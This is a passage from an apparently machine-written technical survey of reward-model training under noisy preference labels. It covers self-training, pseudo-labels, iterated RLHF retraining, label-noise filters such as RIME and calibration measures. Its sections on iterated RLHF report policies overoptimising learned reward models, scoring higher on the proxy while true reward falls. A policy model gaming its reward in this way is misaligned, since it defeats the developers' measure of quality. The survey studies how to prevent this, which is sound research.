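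Their remedy is a small penalty on the square of the average score in each labelled pair, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. The table shows accuracy for users whose comparisons were used in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated from its ratings, and the Reddit users are real annotators of summaries, with 150 labelled examples each.

| Training | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
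|---|---|---|
| Real labels only | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Real labels and centring | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Real labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Real labels, centring and pseudo-labels | 71.6 | 70.9 |

The centring penalty alone hardly changed accuracy within pairs, as expected, because it does not constrain which item in a pair scores higher. Measuring that accuracy before self-training would therefore not have revealed the fault in the scores. Pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 6.5 points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.7 and 1.8 points with it. For new users, whose preferences the method learns from a small set of comparisons, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points across the four settings tested.

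### Designs that bring in outside information

Two other methods show how much self-training designs differ. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen reward model to label new responses from the policy. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model without human labels. This model writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. The table compares these designs with the two above.

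| Method | Source of the pseudo-labels | Filter | Restart | Role of real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Data Smoothing* | Current prediction mixed with the old label | None | No, but returns to the best checkpoint | Starting values only |
| Pace and colleagues | Frozen model that compares responses in pairs | Best and worst of 64 responses, with optional thresholds | New student | Half of the training pairs |
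| Xu, Wei and colleagues | Model from the previous round, calibrated on real labels | Discards uncertain responses | Random restart every round | 60–80% of the weight between the two label losses |
| Liang and colleagues | Eight current verdicts and all earlier pseudo-labels | Discards ties | No | None |

West-of-N (short for "best of N plus worst of N") trains a base model on half of the human comparisons. For each prompt from the other half, the policy writes 64 responses, and the base model runs a tournament to find the best and the worst. These two form a new training pair, with the best as the winner. A student model then learns from equal numbers of human and new pairs.

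The gains depend on selecting extremes. On Reddit summaries, a model trained on half of the human labels was 70.9% accurate. Ordinary self-training, which labels two random responses, lowered accuracy to 70.2%, while West-of-N raised it to 72.5%. A separate preference model also compared the student's choice among 64 responses with a single response from the starting policy. The student's choice won 85.2% of the time without self-training, 85.0% with ordinary self-training and 90.4% with West-of-N.

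Part of this gain may come from the base model, which serves as the teacher, reading both responses together. The base model itself reached 72.5%, so the student matched it but did not surpass it. The student is still more convenient for policy training because it scores responses one at a time.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the selected pairs are correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$ as the number of responses grows. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that probability is at least 80%. The assumption is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every pair, and searching through many responses tends to find those the base model overrates.

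Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring responses does not remove a shared bias either. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. The two selected responses differ more in true quality, which makes the labels more accurate, but they also differ more in any feature the base model wrongly rewards. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the winner will on average be 1.4 standard deviations longer than the loser.

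The researchers also repeated the procedure for several rounds, each time with the previous student as the base model and new responses from the retrained policy. The gain in accuracy on held-out human comparisons shrank, while the student became better at selecting responses from the policy. The held-out pairs contain responses from other models, so the gain could have shrunk because the student was specialising in the policy's responses. The smaller gain could also be an early sign of drift, and only new human judgements of the policy's responses can distinguish the two explanations.

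ConsistRM scores each verdict as +1 or −1, depending on which response it favours. It averages eight current verdicts, adds the average of all earlier pseudo-labels for the same pair, and uses the sign of the sum as the new label. If the eight verdicts average −0.25 and the earlier labels average 0.5, the new label is +1. Verdicts that match the label get a reward of 1, those that contradict it get −1, and a tie gets 0. Critiques that resemble the others also get a small bonus.

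The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same pair. If all eight verdicts agree, the rewards for the verdicts are equal and cancel, which is the sampled version of the zero gradient above. If the verdicts split, training pushes the model towards the label. Without the memory of earlier labels, that label would always be the majority verdict.

The memory protects against a single unlucky vote, but also makes an early mistake hard to undo. If the starting model labels a pair wrongly, the stored average is at its maximum in the wrong direction, so even eight opposing verdicts can only produce a tie. Reversing the label takes at least one unanimous vote against it and, on a later pass, another vote of at least seven to one.

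With Qwen3-8B, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on human labels and 71.7 for majority voting without memory. Of the 1.8-point lead over majority voting, 0.5 points come from the memory and the handling of ties, and 1.3 from the critique bonus. Majority voting raised the average but lowered the score on one benchmark from 78.8 to 74.2, so a higher average can hide a serious decline in some kinds of judgement.

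These improvements started from a model that already judged most pairs correctly. Without human labels, a method has no way to correct a mistaken preference that the starting model and its votes share.

### Choosing which pseudo-labels to keep

A confidence filter relies on the model's probabilities, which label noise can distort. If people's preferences are clear but 20% of the recorded labels are reversed at random, a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model never gives either response more than an 80% chance of being preferred. A threshold of 0.9 then keeps only pairs on which the model is overconfident, for instance because it has memorised a label. The developer needs to correct the loss for flipped labels first, or choose the threshold using trusted comparisons.

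Xu, Wei and colleagues calibrate their scores separately for each user. They give chosen responses a target of 1 and rejected ones a target of 0, then fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. They fit it only to real labels, so pseudo-labels cannot make the filter more lenient. If the threshold is 0.8, the method labels responses above 0.8 as good and those below 0.2 as bad, and sets the rest aside until the next round.

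With 20% of the real labels reversed, this procedure raised accuracy on simulated users from 81.5% to 84.7%. The unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones. When they came entirely from two other models, the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7. A filter fitted to one kind of response is less useful for another, even if its confidence remains high.

Pace and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence pairs improved accuracy and best-of-N selection. They also found that discarding responses the policy was unlikely to write gave a smaller gain in accuracy but helped the student select better responses from the policy. They contrast the benefit of confidence filtering with earlier work on human labels, where it hurt, and suggest that human judgements of close pairs still contain information that a model's guesses lack.

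For the pairs that pass the filter, soft pseudo-labels are better than hard ones when the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated, because hard labels exaggerate preferences.

### Bootstrapped and sampled targets

A model's own prediction can be a useful target if it comes from a later point in the same task, when more is known. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to estimate, at each step of an attempt, the chance that the robot will complete the task. The sampled target for every step is the attempt's final outcome, 0 or 1. The bootstrapped target is the model's own prediction one step later, except at the last step, where it is the outcome.

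If the later predictions are exact, the bootstrapped target has the same average as the sampled target but varies less. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 now and will be either 0.4 or 0.6 after the next step, with equal probability. The sampled target has a variance of 0.25, and the bootstrapped target has a variance of 0.01. But if the later predictions are all 0.1 too high, the bootstrapped target trains the model to predict 0.6, while sampled outcomes still average 0.5.

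The researchers compared both targets on four sets of simulated tasks. These are the averages:

| Measure | Bootstrapped | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during an expert demonstration | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successful attempts rank above failed ones | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error of the final prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

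The large advantage in the first two rows doesn't show that the probabilities are more accurate, because a correct success probability need not rise steadily. It could stay close to 1 throughout a demonstration that was never in danger of failing. The last row does measure accuracy, but only at the end of an attempt, where sampled targets did slightly better. Comparing the accuracy of earlier predictions would require restarting the robot many times from the same intermediate state and counting its successes.

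A slowly changing copy of the model supplies the bootstrapped targets. After every 16 training steps, the copy moves 10% of the way towards the current model, so it takes about 105 steps to close half of any difference between them. Longer intervals generally produced worse rewards in tests, which Wu and colleagues attribute to outdated targets. The delay makes the targets steadier but slows the spread of information from the final outcome.

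A preference pair has no later step, so a delayed prediction for the same pair only pulls the model back towards its earlier predictions. Process reward models could use the robot scheme more directly. Each step in a solution would be labelled with the model's prediction after the next step, and the last step with whether the answer is correct. Like labels from sampled continuations, these labels would measure the chance of reaching a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

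### Signs of self-confirmation

Training loss is an unreliable measure of progress when labels are refreshed, since it can fall when the model improves or when the labels move closer to its predictions. A growing gap between confidence and accuracy is a better warning sign. If average confidence rises from 80% to 90% over two rounds while accuracy on a fixed set of human comparisons stays at 72%, the model has probably been training on its own errors.

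The direction of label changes can also reveal bias. A developer can count how often the refreshed labels favour the longer response, the one with a list or the one in first position, and compare this with trusted human labels. If the original labels favoured the longer response 55% of the time and the refreshed ones do so 70% of the time, the refresh is probably amplifying a bias. Having very few changes is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that has memorised its labels will leave them all unchanged.

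The most direct test is to plant errors. The developer reverses a few hundred trusted labels on clear pairs, leaves a few hundred others intact and checks what the refresh does to both groups. Let $s$ be the share of planted errors that it corrects and $h$ the share of correct labels that it overturns. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the refresh reduces the number of wrong labels only if

$$\varepsilon s > (1-\varepsilon)h.$$

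If the refresh corrects 75% of errors and the flip rate is 20%, it can overturn up to 19% of correct labels before it adds more errors than it removes. At a flip rate of 5%, the limit is 4%, so a refresh must overturn far fewer correct labels when the data are already fairly clean. Because the planted errors are random, this test does not detect a bias that the model shares with its annotators.

### A guarded refresh procedure

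The following procedure limits the main risks. It combines elements of the methods above, but none of those studies tested the whole procedure.

1. Set aside several hundred trusted comparisons that the refresh never changes, and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation.
2. Split the remaining pairs into two halves and train one model on each for a single pass, with a corrected loss if the flip rate is known.
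3. Freeze both models and let each one label the half it has not seen. A model cannot have memorised a label that was never in its training data.
4. Calibrate the predictions on part of the trusted set. For recorded pairs, use a fixed average of the original label and the prediction. For new pairs, keep only confident predictions, as soft labels.
5. Train a new model from the original starting point on these fixed targets, and give real labels at least half of the total weight.
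6. Compare it with a model trained on the original labels alone, using the rest of the trusted set. Check the log loss, the accuracy and the planted errors, and discard the refreshed labels if the new model is no better.

Restarting requires an extra training run, but it prevents memorised labels from carrying over to the new model through its parameters. If there is only enough compute to train one model, the developer should save the model's predictions for each batch before training on that batch, and use those as the frozen predictions.

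Each later round should average the original labels with the model's new predictions. If it starts from the refreshed labels instead, the weight of the human judgement shrinks every round. With equal weights, that weight is a half after one round and an eighth after three.

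## Retraining the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes

Refreshing labels can only improve the judgements on pairs a developer already has. As the policy trains, it starts to write responses unlike the ones in those pairs, and the reward model has to score them without having trained on comparisons of similar responses. Developers usually address this by working in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new pairs of responses, people or an AI judge label them, the developer retrains the reward model, and the policy trains against the new scores.

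In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues retrained their reward model on new comparisons from human annotators as the policy changed, as *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes. *LLM-Auction* (2025) applies a similar loop to advertising in language-model output, with user feedback as the new labels.

### Why old comparisons are not enough

Old labels stay correct when the policy changes, but they can still lead to the wrong reward model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain that a network usually cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the dataset. The best approximation for a different set of responses is generally different, and adding more labels on the old responses will not produce it.

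Their method corrects for the change without new labels. Each old comparison gets a weight that reflects how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is to write the two responses than the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote them:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

On average, the weighted Bradley–Terry loss equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses, but it can have high variance. If the current policy makes every token 5% more likely in two responses of 100 tokens each, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few comparisons can then dominate training, and one flipped label among them can make the reward model much worse. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the variance but introduces some bias. For example, a power of 0.1 reduces a weight of 17,000 to 2.7.

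Ackermann and colleagues reweight the existing comparisons and retrain the reward model after each block of policy updates. They report better policies than standard PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot data. The weights do not depend on which response won, so they do not correct for flipped labels. Reweighting also cannot supply judgements about responses that the old policy almost never wrote, so these require new comparisons.

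### Similar responses carry less information

New comparisons may be harder to learn from than old ones because a policy's responses often become less varied during training, and two good answers usually differ less in quality than a good one and a bad one.

Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels at random. A reward gap of 2.0 then appears as an observed preference of 0.80, and a gap of 0.4 as 0.58. To be fairly confident which response is better, the observed preference $q$ should exceed one half by two standard errors. By the normal approximation, this takes

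$$n \approx \frac{4\,q(1-q)}{(q-\tfrac12)^2}$$

labels, or about 7 for the larger gap and 155 for the smaller one. The second pair therefore needs about 23 times as many labels for the same confidence in the order.

A reward model can combine evidence from pairs that differ in similar ways, so it doesn't have to learn each preference separately. If the pairs differ in only one feature, a label on the closer pair gives about a seventh as much information about that feature's weight as a label on the other pair.

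The flip rate probably rises too, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. At a flip rate of 30%, the gap of 0.4 produces only a 54% preference in the labels, which takes about 640 labels to establish.

When two responses are close in quality, many labels will favour the worse one even if labellers make no mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, but the paper's theory predicts it for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

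Developers can recover some of the signal by sampling more varied responses, selecting pairs on which several reward models disagree, or comparing a new response with one from an earlier policy. The last method should widen the gap in quality, but it also makes the labels more sensitive to differences in style. For example, if the new policy writes longer answers, annotators' preference for length will affect nearly every label.

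### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this retraining loop for four rounds and varied what each round kept from earlier ones. They studied overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and defined the true reward. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. A new reward model, starting from the same base model each time, trained for five passes over the labels. It had 70 million parameters in most runs. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. The researchers repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

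They compared three ways of combining the data, restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned state each round. These are the results in the fourth round:

| Reward model's training data | Pairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All data from all rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50–200 |

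After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

Keeping all the data gives the reward model four times as many pairs, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to this larger training set. When the number of pairs was the same, mixing in old data helped only slightly. The experiment therefore supports keeping old comparisons, which need no further labelling, but it does not establish that they are as useful as new ones. Wolf and colleagues describe no added labelling errors, so the experiment does not test what happens when some rounds have noisier labels than others.

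Reward models from different rounds can also be combined by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. In experiments with 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods did clearly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest improved results substantially and came close to pooling all the data. Both methods require running every reward model during policy training.

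Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting. Ideally, the loop would reach a reward model that stays the same when the developer trains a policy against it, labels the new responses and retrains the reward model. A theorem about repeated retraining guarantees convergence to such a model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses.

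Wolf and colleagues point out that policy training generally violates this condition. Their KL penalty of 0.0001 corresponds to $\beta = 10{,}000$ in the ideal policy $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\beta r}$. Changing the reward gap between two responses by 0.001 would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Actual training stops long before reaching this ideal, but the calculation suggests that a stronger KL penalty would make successive rounds more stable.

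### Where the policy should start

Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned state each round was the most reliable option. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted and used the same data-sampling method improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that moves the starting point partway towards the latest policy by interpolating between their parameters. On average, performance improved steadily with this method, particularly with the larger reward model, but interpolation could not recover runs that had badly overoptimised.

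In iterative DPO, the latest policy usually becomes the reference model for the next round's KL penalty. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this can carry label errors forward. If the policy has learned from wrong labels, the next round's penalty keeps it close to a model that contains those errors.

### RIME and later filtering methods

Research on simulated robots addressed noisy labels and changing policies together. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model trains on the growing collection of comparisons. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter for wrong labels and a better starting point for the reward model.

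The filter uses the log loss of each label. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives a wrong label a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The loss of a wrong label is therefore at least

$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.2$ this is 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. RIME sets its threshold somewhat higher, because clips from a changed policy can also have large losses, and reduces this margin during training. It reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, which the model gives a probability below 0.1%, and discards the other labels above the threshold.

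This bound separates correct and wrong labels only if $\rho$ is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69). When two responses have nearly equal scores, both possible labels have a loss of about $\log 2$, so the filter cannot detect a flipped label. The filter is therefore least useful on close pairs, which are likely to become more common in later rounds.

The filter also needs a reasonable reward model from the start. Before any comparisons are available, RIME rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states and trains the reward model with squared error to predict this exploration reward. Training on comparisons then starts from that model.

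The table shows results with 30% of labels flipped. PEBBLE is the method on which RIME builds.

| Method | Walking (total reward) | Pressing a button (success, %) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22.0 |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 27.8 |
| PEBBLE with absolute error on the probability | 453 | 71.2 |
| PEBBLE without the labels with the largest losses | 572 | 74.1 |
| RIME without the filter | 483 | 25.8 |
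| RIME without the warm start | 457 | 64.7 |
| RIME | 741 | 80.0 |

For hard labels, absolute error on the probability is the symmetric sigmoid loss up to a constant factor. This loss helped greatly on the button task but hardly at all on walking. The warm start mattered most for walking, which had 1,000 labels, while the filter contributed more on the button task, which had 20,000. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 139 for RIME on walking and 27.7 on the button task.

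Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 labels from five students with no background in robotics. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a reward function designed by experts, but a robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips.

A filter based on one model can reinforce that model's mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models that select data for one another. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch with the smallest losses, and the next model trains on them. On one task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, so the selection removed about 70% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones.

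On the button task at the same flip rate, selection raised the success rate from near zero to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. The demonstration alone was not enough. Huang and colleagues also used a vision-language model as the judge. In one task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, but their method still reached about 90% success. In two other tasks, the judge's error rate was as high as 50%, and the method performed poorly.

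Most of these tests flipped labels at random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) instead made errors depend on the clips, for example by flipping the labels of pairs with the closest predicted rewards. RIME deteriorated significantly in some of these settings, and methods without a filter outperformed it in most of them. On the walking task, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to differences in joint torque than with random flips.

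Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, learn one representation of all the preferred clips and reward behaviour that resembles it, instead of fitting individual pairs. Performance stayed stable with up to 20% wrong labels, but every method they tested declined at 40%. They used fixed datasets, so their results do not show how the method would perform with a changing policy. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) addresses feedback from several experts.

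### Using comparisons to improve demonstrations

Comparisons can also improve the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this with unreliable demonstrations and comparisons in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. In most experiments, a smaller language model provided both to train a larger one.

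The method splits the demonstrations in half and fine-tunes one model on each half. Each model writes alternatives for the half it was not trained on, and the judge compares them with the existing demonstrations. Each round replaces up to 15% of the demonstrations with preferred alternatives, then trains a new model from the original base on the updated set.

This outperformed DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. DPO improved little or not at all on supervised fine-tuning. It worked well and needed only a weak KL penalty when the comparisons were perfect, but unreliable comparisons required a strong penalty to avoid overoptimisation, and that penalty also kept the model close to its faulty starting point.

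Whether refinement helps depends on the alternatives as well as the judge. Suppose a share $a$ of the demonstrations and a share $b$ of the alternatives are correct, independently of each other. If the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability $c$, accuracy rises when

$$c\,b(1-a) > (1-c)\,a(1-b).$$

If demonstrations and alternatives are equally accurate, the judge only has to be right more than half the time. If 70% of demonstrations but only 50% of alternatives are correct, it has to be right more than 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the model worse.

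They also ran two rounds with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better than DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model.

The experiments vary both the training method and the starting model, because refinement restarts from the base model each round while DPO continues from the previous round's model. Ye and colleagues also did not test a separate reward model with PPO. Their results are a good reason to check the demonstrations before paying for more comparisons, but they do not show that a retrained reward model would have failed.

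### Choosing a loss for several rounds

None of these studies compared losses over several rounds of reward-model training for language models, so the recommendations below are inferences from the mathematics and the experiments above.

A developer who corrects the loss for flipped labels should estimate a separate flip rate for each round. Suppose the rate is 10% in the first round and 30% in the second, but the developer uses the average of 20% for both. A true 90% preference appears as 82% in the first round and 66% in the second. The target of the unbiased loss is then 103% in the first round, which no finite reward gap can match, and 77% in the second. A small trusted sample from each round can reveal differences in the flip rate.

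When some rounds of labels are noisier than others, adding the flips to the model's prediction is also a better correction than the unbiased loss. When two responses have equal scores, the unbiased loss gives each first-round label a gradient magnitude of 0.63 and each second-round label 1.25, so the noisier second-round labels have twice as much influence. Adding the flips to the prediction gives magnitudes of 0.40 and 0.20 instead, so the noisier labels have half as much influence.

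Bradley–Terry scores can also change scale from one round to the next. If retraining doubles every reward gap, the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. As with refreshed labels, the developer can prevent this by normalising scores on a fixed set of reference responses. Normalising on each round's new responses instead would inflate reward gaps if those responses became more alike. For example, if the standard deviation of their scores fell from 2.0 to 0.4, a gap of 0.4 would be normalised to 1.0 instead of 0.2.

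Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change its preferences, but it can change which response wins when a developer takes the lowest score from several models. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 3, while another gives them 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Subtracting 4 from both of the first model's scores changes the lowest scores to 1 and −1, so A wins. The models therefore need a common zero point, such as the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Averaging scores does not require one, but it gives more influence to models with larger gaps between their scores.

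If every pair contains two responses from the same round, the comparisons do not directly show whether responses improved between rounds. A few comparisons between old and new responses can provide this link. Old absolute ratings can help as well. For a rating $t$ of an old response with score $r$, the developer can add the term

$$\lambda\,(a r + b - t)^2$$

to the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. Here $a$ and $b$ convert scores to the rating scale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. The developer should fit $a$ and $b$ in the first round and then freeze them, because refitting would allow the scores to drift again. Ratings are less useful once most new responses deserve the top mark, when only comparisons can separate them. Asking annotators to rate a few old responses again each round will show whether their standards have changed.

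The safest default is to restart the reward model from the same base model each round and train it for one pass on all comparisons collected so far. The final model then trains on each label only once. If it continued from the previous model and trained on all the data every round, it would have trained on first-round labels four times by the fourth round, with more opportunity to memorise the wrong ones. Continuing on new pairs alone avoids this repetition, but the model may forget what it learned from the old ones. Restarting takes more compute than training on new pairs alone. Over four rounds of equal size, it processes ten rounds' worth of pairs instead of four.

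Wolf and colleagues restarted the reward model in every experiment, so they did not measure the benefit of restarting. RIME's warm start comes before any preference labels, so it cannot carry over their errors and is not evidence for continuing from the previous round's model. A similar approach for language models would be to train a reward model once on reliable ratings and start every round from that saved model.

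## Measuring calibration when the test labels are also noisy

After each round of training, a developer tests the reward model on held-out comparisons. Their labels usually come from the same annotators or AI judge as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. Random errors in the test labels make models look less accurate than they are and can make a well-calibrated model look worse than a badly calibrated one.

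### Three measures of a preference probability

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The developer sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|f_b - \bar p_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average and $f_b$ is the share that came true. Preference datasets often list the winner first, which would make every label 1 and every $f_b$ equal to 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, therefore counts each pair in both orders. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.3, the pair counts once as a prediction of 0.3 that came true and once as a prediction of 0.7 that did not.

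The other two measures are also used as training losses. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probability, and the held-out log loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on test pairs.

Suppose people prefer one response by 90 to 10 in half of the test pairs and by 60 to 40 in the other half. The table compares four models on clean labels. The first three favour the response most people prefer in every pair, so their accuracy is 75%.

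| Model's predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities (0.9 and 0.6) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| 0.75 for every pair | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| Correct reward gaps, doubled (0.99 and 0.69) | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

ECE is zero for the two models that treat all pairs alike, because each predicts the average outcome for every pair. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that measures based on bins can favour models that collapse to a single prediction in this way. ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. With 500 test pairs spread evenly over five levels of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

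The Brier score and log loss do penalise the uninformative models, but they rank the middle two in opposite orders. A squared error cannot exceed 1, so the Brier score penalises exaggerated gaps on clear pairs only lightly. Predicting 0.999 for a true 99% preference adds 0.00008 to the Brier score and 0.014 to the log loss, although the predicted odds are ten times too high. But the log loss is very sensitive to wrong labels. One wrong label on a pair with a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the total loss, roughly as much as 20 ordinary pairs.

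Neither measure reaches zero for a perfect model when people disagree, so the values are useful only for comparing models on the same test set. None of the three measures shows whether a model is too confident or too cautious. The developer can check this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the response it favours. The difference is +9 points for the model with doubled gaps.

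### What flipped test labels do

Suppose 10% of the test labels are reversed at random. A calibrated prediction of 0.9 then matches the test label only $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time, and a true accuracy of 85% is measured as 78%. As noted earlier, comparisons of accuracy remain valid.

Noisy test labels can make the worse-calibrated model look better calibrated. The next table covers only pairs with a true 90% preference. One model predicts 0.9, and the other predicts 0.82, the recorded frequency it learned from training labels with the same flip rate as the test labels.

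| Prediction | ECE, clean labels | ECE, 10% flipped | Log loss, clean labels | Log loss, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| 0.82 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.471 |

On the flipped labels, the worse model scores better on both measures. A developer who chooses a training loss by held-out log loss on these labels will therefore tend to reject one that corrects for flips.

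If the test labels have a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, an observed frequency or accuracy $\tilde f$ can be converted back with

$$f = \frac{\tilde f - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, $(0.78 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.85$. Applying the formula to $f_b$ in each bin corrects the ECE. The unbiased training loss from earlier corrects the log loss, bringing the 0.501 in the table back to 0.325. As in training, the correction also increases random error, by a factor of 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 2.5 at 30%.

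The correction assumes that label flips are random and equally common on all pairs. Suppose instead that annotators never err on clear pairs but reverse 20% of the labels on close ones, so that the average is still 10%. On clear pairs, a correct prediction of 0.9 matches the label 90% of the time. The formula converts this to 100%, so the model looks underconfident. On close pairs, a correct prediction of 0.6 matches the label 56% of the time, which the formula converts to 57.5%, so the model looks overconfident.

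The most confident bin provides a partial check on the flip rate $\varepsilon$. If labels are flipped at random, the observed frequency in any bin can exceed $1-\varepsilon$ only by chance. So if predictions near 1 match the test labels 96% of the time, the flip rate on those pairs is at most about 4%, though it may differ on other pairs.

A bias that the training and test labels share still passes every one of these tests.

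Calibration measures also depend on whether each test label records a single vote or a majority. If a model correctly predicts that 90% of people prefer a response, a single vote will favor that response 90% of the time, but the majority of three independent votes will favor it 97% of the time. A correct model would therefore look too cautious when tested against majority labels.

### Why temperature scaling cannot undo flips

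Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct miscalibrated probabilities. It divides every reward gap by one number $T$, which the developer chooses to minimise the log loss on held-out labels. It can correct a model whose gaps are all inflated by the same factor, like the third model in the first table.

Flips in the training labels, as noted earlier, shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%:

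| True preference | True gap | Learned gap | Share kept | After rescaling to fix the 90% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% | 62% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% | 90% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% | 94% |

Multiplying the reward gaps by 2.1 restores the 90% preference but leaves the clearest preference far too weak. A developer also needs clean labels to find that factor. If the held-out labels contain the same flips, a model that has learned the recorded frequencies already has the lowest possible log loss, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the gaps unchanged.

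If the flip rate is known, the conversion formula above can correct each predicted probability separately, turning 0.74 into 0.9 and 0.794 into 0.99. This is enough for reporting probabilities or filtering pairs. It does not produce new scores for policy training, because the corrected gaps between responses A and B and between B and C need not sum to the corrected gap between A and C.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and the true scores are exactly additive. The true score gap between A and C is then 4.39. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded frequencies imply gaps of 1.05 for A and B, 1.05 for B and C, and 1.34 for A and C, although the first two should sum to the third. A model with one score per response cannot fit all three gaps, and multiplying its scores by a common factor after training cannot recover the original ones, so the correction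 has to be made in the training loss.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning are more flexible. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, and histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. With enough clean labels, either could learn how to stretch the predictions unevenly, as random label flips require. But both adjust every prediction of 0.74 in the same way, so they cannot help when the errors depend on the content.

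### Calibration of preference reward models

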